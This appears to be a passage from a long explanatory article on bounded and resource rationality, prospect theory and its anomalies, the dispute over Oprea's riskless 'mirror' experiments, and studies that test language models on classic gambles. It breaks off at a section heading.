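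Bounded optimality is possible by definition, since some program must be the best or tied for best, but that program is hard to find. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that it is unclear which problems designers should expect an agent to face, and that even when they know, the best design is usually itself too hard to compute.

### Human shortcuts as a good use of limited resources

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They judge a mental strategy by

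expected utility of the resulting decision − expected cost of the time and effort spent on it.

Researchers first describe the problem and make assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and how much time or effort each one takes. They then derive the best strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two differ.

This might explain a habit called probability matching. If one button pays off 70% of the time and another pays off the remaining 30%, people often press the first about 70% of the time. They win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always pressing the first button would win 70%. Someone who imagines a single outcome before each press and picks the button that would win will do exactly this. In a model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, imagining one outcome earns the most per unit of time if pressing the button takes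 at most three times as long as imagining an outcome. More thought becomes worthwhile as the stakes rise, and people do move towards always choosing the better option when the payments are larger.

### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

Once a theory takes into account the time and effort of thinking, a researcher can defend almost any behaviour by choosing how heavily to weigh them. For example, suppose the house seller's lowest acceptable price is $17,000 instead of $15,000. The next offer has a 0.3 chance of being higher, by $1,500 on average, so this price is optimal if waiting costs $450. Every lowest acceptable price between $10,000 and $20,000 is optimal for some waiting cost, so an observer who knows only the seller's price can't tell whether it was a good choice.

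Bates, Sims and Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They complain that researchers assume limited time in one study, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third, which invites "just-so" stories. They would rather use the same limit in every study, on how much information the mind can store or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the mind has different kinds of limits, and that researchers should measure them separately or test them on new behaviour. They admit that the limits are difficult to measure and that their models can be hard to refute in practice.

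Some of the work does pass a stricter test. In one experiment, people chose between bets whose payoffs they had to uncover one at a time. A computer search found that when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to check only what each bet paid in that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. Nobody had described this rule before, and a later experiment confirmed that people used it in just those cases.

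People can also fall short of this standard. In planning tasks, participants earned about 86% of the best possible score for balancing good decisions against time spent, and their steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. These percentages depend on how heavily the researchers assumed time spent should be penalized.

The objection therefore defeats only explanations that choose a cost after seeing the behaviour rather than in advance. Even a successful explanation doesn't settle whether people ought to think this way. In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (2020), the philosopher Matteo Colombo accepts resource-rational analysis as a research method but finds it unconvincing as a standard of rationality.

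### Deciding how long to think

Thinking takes time and effort, so a rational person should stop when more thought would no longer improve the decision enough to be worth it. But working out when to stop also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give to that. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original decision.

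They avoid the regress by having a designer choose the program in advance, so that the agent only has to run it. A chess player who always moves within three minutes doesn't have to decide how long to think about each move. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people's programs come mostly from evolution and learning.

This explains how thinking can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it stops at the best moment. A designer still faces the intractable problem that Das describes. Evolution and learning need many similar situations with clear consequences, so they help less with one-time decisions, such as whether to emigrate. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may have to use rules of thumb even to choose between rules of thumb.

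### When a simple rule predicts better

In bounded optimality and resource rationality, a simple rule is a way to save effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such rules, called heuristics, can also make predictions more accurate by ignoring information. In his theory of ecological rationality, a heuristic is rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it.

Suppose a baker wants to estimate average daily sales at each of two shops. The true averages are 52 and 48 loaves, and sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. The baker doesn't know these figures and has four days of records from each shop. A detailed rule estimates each shop's average from its own records. A simple rule uses the average of all the records for both shops.

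The detailed rule has an expected squared error of 10² / 4 = 25. The simple rule is always wrong about the difference between the shops, which adds 2² = 4, but it averages twice as many days, so chance adds only 10² / 8 = 12.5. Its total error is lower, at 16.5. With 40 days of records from each shop, the detailed rule predicts better, with an error of 2.5 compared to 5.25 for the simple rule. The simple rule predicts better with up to 12 days of records from each shop.

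A defender of expected utility theory can reply that neither rule is ideal. A baker who knew how much shops typically differ could use Bayes' rule to combine that knowledge with the records, and would do at least as well on average as with either of the two rules. This reply works only if the baker has that knowledge.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage intended his theory only for what he called small worlds, in which a person can list all the relevant states and the outcome of each option in each state. He thought nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility in advance. Later writers use "large world" for a situation in which nobody can make the list.

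Ellsberg's urn is a small world because the ball must be red, black or yellow, even though the proportions are unknown. Opening a restaurant is a large-world problem. Most people who opened one in 2019 hadn't considered a pandemic, so they had no probability for it. They could have added a state called "something else", but they could hardly have judged how well each option would turn out in it. A faster computer can't supply possibilities that nobody has thought of, though it does help with chess, where the rules fix every possible game and the only obstacle is how many there are.

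In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) argue that in large worlds the best solution is ill-defined and probabilities may lose their meaning. They built a simulated household assistant that uses simple heuristics to work out which object a person means by a request such as "place a fruit on the table". The assistant consistently outperformed systems based on language models, but it also used logical reasoning and a structured record of each user's habits, so the heuristics alone may not explain its advantage.

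Lieder and Griffiths propose that a person in an unfamiliar environment use the heuristic that does best on average across all the environments that fit what the person knows. This again requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each. They acknowledge that researchers have so far applied methods for finding good heuristics only to simple laboratory tasks whose structure is fully known.

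## Experiments on people choosing under risk

Most experiments on choice under risk use gambles with one or two payoffs and known probabilities, so the calculation is short. People still depart from expected utility theory in systematic ways. Psychologists described the main departures in the 1970s. Economists still disagree about whether these departures are mistakes or reflect what people really want.

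### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which describes how people choose rather than how they should choose. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also multiply these values by decision weights, which differ from the probabilities that expected utility theory uses.

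Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions in 1992. For their median participant, a gain of x dollars had a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars had a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the last, for losses as well as gains. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The decision weight for a gain with probability p was

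w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

and for losses the exponent was 0.69 instead of 0.61. A 0.1 chance of winning gets a weight of 0.19, and a 0.9 chance gets only 0.71.

With these functions, a 10% chance of $25 has a value of 0.186 × 25^0.88 = 3.16. A certain $3.70 has the same value, so this person would give up a sure $3 for the gamble, although its expected payoff is only $2.50. The same calculation for three other gambles gives the fourfold pattern:

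| Gamble | Expected payoff | Equally good sure amount | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | seeks it |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | avoids it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | seeks it |

One person can therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Loss aversion shows up in gambles that mix gains and losses. With the same figures, a person would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $10 unless it could also win them at least about $27.

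The weights also explain the common Allais choices, much as Buchak's risk-weighted theory does. Buchak defends such weights as rational, but Kahneman and Tversky did not.

### The same choice, worded as a gain or a loss

Kahneman and Tversky showed the effect of the reference point with two problems. They told one group of 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. A second group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

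Both problems offer a choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the sure amount, compared with 31% of the second. If the two groups were alike, the wording would have changed at least 53% of people's answers.

Prospect theory predicts the switch. In the theory, 500 has 0.54 times the value of 1,000, and an even chance has a weight of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses. Both weights are below 0.54, so people should prefer the sure gain to the gamble but prefer the gamble to the sure loss. The switch is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by rewording the same decision problem. No utility function for final wealth can justify it.

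### Preference reversals

The way an experimenter asks for a preference can also reverse it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers who staked their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

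They proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, but that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose.

A dealer can use someone with such preferences as a money pump. If the person prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4 but would rather have the safer one, the dealer can sell them the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. Either the price or the choice misrepresents what the person wants, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

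### Description and experience

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see the odds in writing. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of each gamble with people who learned about it by drawing sample outcomes. In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble attracted 36% of those who read the description and 88% of those who sampled.

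Small samples explain part of this gap. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a bad outcome has a 0.9^7 = 48% chance of never seeing it. They may then choose as though it couldn't happen, while someone who reads a description of the option gives that outcome too much weight. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) describes the result as a reversal of probability weighting and cites studies in which the Allais choices become rarer or disappear as people gain experience.

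### The same anomalies without any risk

Oprea, an economist, ran an experiment to find out whether people value gambles oddly because gambles are risky or because they are hard to evaluate. He presented each gamble as a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. The risky version paid the amount in one randomly chosen box. The riskless version, which he called a mirror, paid the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. A mirror has one correct value, so someone who takes a sure $18 instead of this one loses $4.50.

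In each row of a list, participants chose between the boxes and a sure amount, which rose by $1 per row. The row where they switched to the sure amount showed how much they valued the boxes. The main group of 184 people, recruited online, valued 12 gambles and the 12 matching mirrors. Across the main experiment and its variants, 673 people took part.

The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the expected payoff with gambles (a correlation of 0.68). Only 14% of people showed the anomalies in gambles but not in mirrors, as we would expect if attitudes to risk cause the anomalies.

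Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The fourfold pattern was weaker among students playing for five times the stakes, and in this group it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles. Loss aversion was 54% as strong. Replacing the list with another way of eliciting valuations changed them about four times as much as removing the risk did.

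Oprea concludes that many people avoid the effort of working out what a gamble is worth to them and use a rough shortcut instead. He doesn't deny that people have real attitudes to risk, but he argues that their valuations of gambles are a poor measure of those attitudes, so policymakers should not treat the anomalies as evidence of what people want.

### Confused participants or a common shortcut?

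Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and attributed the results to participants' confusion. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror equalled its exact value, while the median valuations of gambles followed prospect theory. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

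Careless answers can produce averages that resemble the fourfold pattern. Suppose that 80% of participants value every mirror correctly and 20% pick a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The average valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, which is too high. For a mirror worth $22.50, the average is $20.50, which is too low. The medians stay close to the correct values. People who answer carelessly probably do so for both gambles and mirrors, which would also produce a correlation between the two.

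In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects mainly to the use of medians. Even among participants without comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task. About 75% of all departures went in that direction, and valuations of mirrors and gambles remained correlated. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the payment rule. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a gamble.

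This reply weakens the claim that most participants mistook mirrors for gambles, but it doesn't rule out careless answers. On a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of the possible amounts lie above $2.50 and 75% lie above $6.25, the value of a mirror with 25 full boxes. Random answers would therefore also differ from the correct value mostly in the direction prospect theory predicts.

A choice between two options avoids this problem, because random answers produce an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea, however, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between gambles.

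In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the anomalies can occur without risk but disputes that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their value function partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which doesn't involve risk. They also wrote that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker therefore thinks complexity helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion rather than replacing them. He and Oprea largely agree that the anomalies are irrational, but they partly disagree about the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever people choose, while Oprea uses it only for what is good for people by their own standards.

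### Hard comparisons make choices noisy

Complexity also affects choices between ordinary gambles. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, built an index of how hard two gambles are to compare. In 2,220 problems, they offered people a bonus for identifying the gamble with the higher expected payoff, then used each problem's features to predict how often people would get it wrong.

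The most important feature was how much two gambles differ beyond the difference in their expected payoffs. This score is the average gap between their outcomes, matched in order from worst to best, minus the difference in expected payoff. A sure $12 and a sure $10 score 0, because the average gap and the difference in expected payoff are both 2. A sure $10 and an even chance of $20 or nothing score 10, because the average gap is 10 and the expected payoffs are equal.

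Enke and Shubatt applied the index to about one million decisions in 11,000 problems. People contradicted their own earlier answers more often in problems with higher complexity scores (a correlation of 0.56). From the simplest problems to the most complex, the rates of contradicting an earlier answer and of choosing the lower expected payoff each rose by 35 to 39 percentage points. A statistical model of the choices fitted 14% better when its random error could grow with complexity. Adding all the components of prospect theory improved the fit by less.

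Random errors can make people who care only about expected payoff seem to like or dislike risk. Suppose such people choose between a sure $10 and a gamble worth $11 on average. If 90% take the gamble when it is easy to evaluate, but only 60% take a more complicated one with the same average, they seem to dislike risk. If the gamble is worth $9 on average, the same kind of error makes them seem to like risk. The index relies on the assumption that whatever makes expected payoffs hard to compare also makes it hard for people to tell which gamble they prefer. This assumption is supported by the fact that the index predicts how unsure people feel about their choices.

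### Three tests for a mistaken choice

An experiment can balance its problems so that random errors don't favour either option. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which more than 4,000 participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's expected payoff in half the problems and $1 below it in the other half, so people choosing either at random or by expected payoff would take the sure amount half the time. Participants took it about 75% of the time.

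Ordinary diminishing utility can't explain this much caution over $30. Someone with $9,000 and a square-root utility function would give up less than one cent in expected winnings to swap a 50% chance of winning $30 for a sure payment.

The researchers also tested the common ratio effect, which is related to the Allais paradox. Someone who prefers a sure $23 to an 80% chance of $30 should also prefer a 20% chance of $23 to a 16% chance of $30, because dividing both probabilities by five doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. But people chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down problems. Random error could explain some of this drop, since it pulls the share of safe choices towards 50%.

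The study compared three ways of detecting choices that someone with the same information and goals could improve. In one, participants filled in the probabilities and payments of each option. Those who did so correctly took the sure amount slightly more often (75% against 67%), so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. However, this test missed about a quarter of the errors in riskless problems, where the right answer is known.

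In another test, people reported how confident they were. They took the sure amount 43% of the time when their confidence was below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. By this test, the risky choices look like mistakes, because people made them more often when they were less confident.

The last test, Oprea's comparison with riskless versions, at first seemed to support the opposite conclusion. People took the "safe" option in 64% of the riskless problems, where the correct rate was again 50%. But the pattern came mainly from people who thought the riskless problems were risky. Participants took the "safe" option 71% of the time when their own descriptions of the options included risk that wasn't there, and 53% of the time otherwise.

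Bernheim and colleagues then ran a version closer to Oprea's, with identical displays for risky and riskless problems. Reminding participants that the riskless problems involved no risk reduced the share of "safe" choices in those problems from 60% to 53%, while the share in risky problems stayed close to 77%. Participants who made no comprehension errors were, if anything, more cautious with real risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution and comprehension errors both come from low effort. Together, these results suggest that complexity explains much of the randomness in people's choices but not most of their caution.

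The confidence test has its own problem. People may report low confidence simply because a gamble might turn out badly. The reason participants gave most often was that they couldn't know what they would get. Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the question with a follow-up in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*. Of the answers that gave this as the main reason, 74% came from people who said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred.

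Enke and Graeber suggest that some anomalies are neither mistakes nor preferences. A person who knows their attitude to risk but can't do the calculation could choose better with help. But someone unsure of their own attitude may already be choosing sensibly given that doubt, and an adviser who knew no more about them could not do better.

### What an adviser should do with an anomaly

An assistant that chooses for someone has to take a side in this dispute. Suppose a user keeps choosing a sure $14 over a 50% chance of $30. If this is a mistake, the assistant should take the gamble, which would earn the user $1 more on average. If it is a preference, the assistant should respect it and take the $14.

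An assistant has the strongest case for correcting a user when the user's answers conflict. To check for conflicts, it can describe the same choice once as a gain and once as a loss, or ask the user both to choose between options and to price them. If the answers differ, it can show the user the conflict and the final amounts, then ask again. If the user still has the same preference, the assistant should respect it, even if it violates an axiom. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly calling a choice a mistake is worse than missing a real mistake, because it can justify overruling what a person freely chose.

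Anomalies also distort the utilities that an assistant infers from a user's answers. The person in the table finds a sure $17 as good as a 90% chance of $25. Under expected utility theory, $17 must then be worth 90% as much to them as $25, which implies that they hardly care about the last $8. If the 90% chance instead has a decision weight of 0.71, $17 is worth 71% as much to them as $25, which is close to the ratio of the dollar amounts, 68%. Wakker recommends correcting people's choices in this way, for both probability weighting and loss aversion, before using them to give advice. The correction is justified only if those two tendencies are mistakes.

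### From laboratory gambles to decisions in life

Laboratory gambles are weak evidence of how often people decide badly in their own lives. The stakes are small. In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, participants had a 20% chance of a bonus that averaged $8.70. Diminishing utility is a much better reason to refuse a fair bet on one's house than a fair bet on $30. The experimenter also supplies the options and the probabilities, and usually sets the reference point. Outside the laboratory, an employee who gets a smaller raise than expected may see it as a gain or a loss, and prospect theory doesn't specify which.

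People may make larger errors in real decisions than in experiments, because real decisions are more complex, or smaller ones, because they can take their time, ask for advice and learn from earlier results. Often there is no known correct answer to compare their choices with. Enke and Graeber, who study such decisions professionally, write that they aren't fully certain how much of their money to hold in shares, or whether their health insurance is the best for them.

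## Experiments that give language models the same gambles

The gambles that psychologists wrote for people are short texts, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. The results of these studies seem to contradict each other. In some, the models calculate expected payoffs almost perfectly, in others they repeat human anomalies, and in others their choices depend on which option is listed first.

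### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles. Each gamble pays the amount shown or nothing. The last column adds the choice of a person whose utility is the square root of the prize:

| Pair | Gamble A | Gamble B | Higher expected payoff | Choice with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A (33 against 32.64) | B |
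| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A (4,000 against 3,500) | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B (0.80 against 0.70) | B |

The pairs also appeared with losses in place of gains, in both orders, with and without a request for an explanation, and as lists of past payoffs instead of stated odds. This made 324 questions for each model.

For every question, the researchers recorded how often a model chose a given gamble and compared that share with the choice of an agent that maximises expected payoff. A correlation of 1 means the model's choices follow the agent's from question to question. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 0.5, and people scored 0.14. None of the leading models closely resembled people; Claude Haiku 4.5 came nearest, with a correlation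 of 0.42 between its choices and theirs.

A low correlation may only reflect caution, since the person in the last column agrees with the agent on just one pair in three. Swapping the order of the two gambles is a fairer test, because order shouldn't affect anyone's choice. The swap hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

Ge and colleagues also describe the conversational models as sensitive to framing. However, their test compares winning 5,000 with losing 5,000, which are different decisions, so it doesn't measure a framing effect in the usual sense. It gives full marks for choosing A with gains and B with losses, or the reverse. An agent that maximises expected payoff does this, and so does someone who takes the sure gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. Someone who dislikes risk in both cases takes the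 sure gain, accepts the sure loss and scores zero. This scoring may be why people did better on the test than the conversational models.

### Past payoffs instead of odds

In most of the questions, the models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and had to work out the odds themselves. Every leading model's choices then became less like those of the expected-payoff agent. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Smaller reasoning models that anyone can download also changed a lot. People's choices became more like the agent's.

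The limit on how much text these models can read at once can't explain the gap, because 100 payoffs use only a tiny part of it. The leading conversational models also did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

Some change is reasonable, because a list of payoffs contains less information than the odds. In the first pair, A is better by only 0.36 on average. If someone draws 100 payoffs from each gamble, B has the higher average almost half the time, and a model that chooses B after seeing such a list has not made a mistake.

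### What training in mathematics changes

Several developers publish a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model, so researchers can compare kinds of training. Ge and colleagues found that versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the reasoning group, even when they were small. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B was far closer to the expected-payoff agent than the conversational version was.

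The researchers could also examine the Olmo 3 models at intermediate stages of training. The difference was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later stages had no systematic effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the training changes how a model values gambles or just makes it write out a calculation before answering.

Asking models for mathematical explanations was less effective than training them in mathematics. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the agent, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The researchers didn't test whether the order of explanation and choice matters.

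### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A preregistered experiment in May 2026 tested four models for the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning setting. In 28 pairs of bets, one bet offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one, with equal or fairly close expected payoffs. Eight more pairs included one bet that was plainly better. In separate sessions, each model chose between the two bets in a pair and named a selling price for each. The experiment repeated every question ten times in each of three wordings, for a total of 25,920 calls to the models.

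The inconsistency rate is the probability that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the two bets differently. Let c be the share of sessions in which the model chooses the safer bet, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer bet has the higher price. The rate is then

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in 8 of 10 sessions but prices it higher in only 30% of comparisons. If we pair its choices with its prices at random, they conflict in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs. Even with the most favourable pairing, 0.8 − 0.3 = 50% would still conflict.

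In the main wording, the models' choices conflicted with their prices an average of 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that chose by tossing a coin would score 50%, so the direction of the conflicts is more informative than the total. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher 38.9% of the time, and did the opposite 9.5% of the time. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. Purely random answers would make both conflicts equally common. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets when the answer was clear.

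The rate splits equal prices evenly between the two bets, so it can be above zero even when a model's answers don't conflict. A model that gives two bets the same price and always chooses the safer one has c = 1 and v = 0.5, so it scores 50%, all in the direction typical of people. Since many pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs, such ties may account for part of the result.

The remaining conflicts matter to anyone who uses a model to rank things. Suppose a builder has one enquiry with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,200 job. Each is worth $240 on average. A model might recommend calling the first customer but give the second a higher value when asked to score them.

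### A battery of classic questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested a wider range of human biases, but on models from 2023 and 2024. They put 16 questions from the psychological literature to 12 models, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether people ignore how common something is when they judge its probability. The researchers classified each answer as rational, the typical human mistake, or neither.

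Larger and newer models did better on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. But larger and newer models did worse on the preference questions. Claude 3 Opus mostly made the human mistake on four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one.

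A forecasting task gave similar results for beliefs. The models saw a chart of a randomly varying quantity and predicted its next values. Like people, small models overestimated how long high or low values would last. Large models were roughly right about the next value, but they made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead or when the prompt told them more about how the quantity was generated.

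Bini and colleagues use a different standard of rationality from Ge and colleagues. One of their questions is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems that describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses. They count an answer as rational if the model takes the sure amount both times, so a model can be cautious as long as it is consistent. A model that gambles both times is equally consistent, but they classify its answer as neither rational nor human-like.

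### Problems the models have read before

Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, and language models learn from such text. A model may therefore repeat a remembered answer instead of making a choice, a problem that researchers call contamination. This can make a model look more rational on belief questions, for which textbooks usually give the correct answer, and less rational on preference questions, for which they also report what most people chose. Larger models remember more of what they have read, so contamination alone could produce the opposite trends that Bini and colleagues found. Bini and colleagues suggest that the human-like preferences arise instead because developers train models on human ratings of the models' answers, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

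Changing the numbers helps, but a model may still recognise the problem. Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of classic gambles, yet their first pair is gambles C and D from the Allais problem with the prizes divided by 25.

A better test changes a problem so that the remembered answer no longer fits. Huang and colleagues did this with the St. Petersburg game, both by cutting it off after 20 tosses and by changing the player's circumstances. In one version, the player has $10,000 and can play 100 times at a fixed price. Thirteen of the 28 models bid up to the limit of $100 a game. Anyone who plays all 100 games at that price stakes everything they own and has less than a 3% chance of winning it back, because breaking even almost always requires a prize of at least $8,192. An agent that maximises expected payoff would still accept, since the expected payoff is infinite.

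In another version, the player had either $100 or $10,000. Thirteen models offered nearly all of the money in both cases, and ten responded only weakly to the difference. Only six models consistently raised their bids as the player's job changed from sorting farm produce to nursing to managing computer systems. Telling the models to imagine being human left about two thirds of the response patterns unchanged. The modest bids in the original game therefore don't show that the models weigh a possible loss against what the player can afford. Huang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for most models and asked for only a number, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

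### Fitting prospect theory to a model

Some researchers summarise a model's choices by estimating the parameters of prospect theory, such as the weight it gives to losses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested whether these estimates are meaningful. They gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times each. For two of the models, the theory predicted the choices too poorly to be useful. The estimated weight on losses ranged from 0.01, where losses barely affect the model's choices, to 4. The comparable estimate for people was 2.63.

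They then replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". To measure what probability a model assigned to a phrase, they offered the model a choice between a prize whose chance was described by that phrase and the same prize with a numerical probability. They varied the number until the model chose each option half the time. The models broadly agreed with one another, and with people, about which phrases express higher probabilities.

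When the researchers replaced the probabilities in the original gambles with the closest phrases, the estimated curvature of the value function changed little for most models, but the weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities changed more. Some of this may be because the phrases don't match the probabilities exactly. But a user who writes "probably" instead of "70%" may still get a different recommendation.

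The estimates are also unreliable when there are few gambles. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human answers. The exponent of the value function was 0.87 in one version, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, and 0.04 in the other. For GPT-5.1, they report a best estimate of 0.87 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 1.35, which doesn't include that estimate. An exponent below 1 normally indicates caution with gains and one above 1 a taste for risk, and three pairs of gambles are too few to tell which describes the model.

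Wang and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive answers, so they told the stronger models not to calculate expected payoffs. The results for those models therefore show how they choose without their most reliable method.

### Models of 2026

The newest models mostly do use that method. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, to find the amount at which each model switched to the sure option. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model should switch at about 9.5 because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

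They also reworded the question in 37 ways and tried adding 31 sentences, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. The switching point moved by less than 0.2 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by between 0.4 and 1.5 tokens, depending on the kind of change.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models' choices have become more stable because models increasingly calculate expected payoffs, and a calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question. In support, they found that older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make calculation easier. But models' choices can also be stable without maximising expected payoff. When a bad result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the gamble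 under every wording.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of cases when the gamble had the higher expected payoff and in 3% when it had the lower one. The older GPT-4o mini took it in 83% and 54% of cases. When the expected payoffs were equal, GPT-5.2 took the gamble only 28% of the time, so it still preferred the safer option.

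Larger stakes make the models more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing to avoid the smallest and about 8% to avoid the largest.

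Diminishing utility can justify much of the caution about gambles for millions. Someone with $9,000 and logarithmic utility should give up about 13% of the average payoff to avoid the $10 million gamble. But diminishing utility can't justify giving up 50 cents to avoid the $10 gamble, just as it can't explain people's caution over $30.

Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the payoff. Claude Opus 5 switched to the sure option at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and at 8.0 when playing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. Neither model had any information about the person's attitude to risk, so neither response is clearly better.

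### When the number in the question is the wrong one

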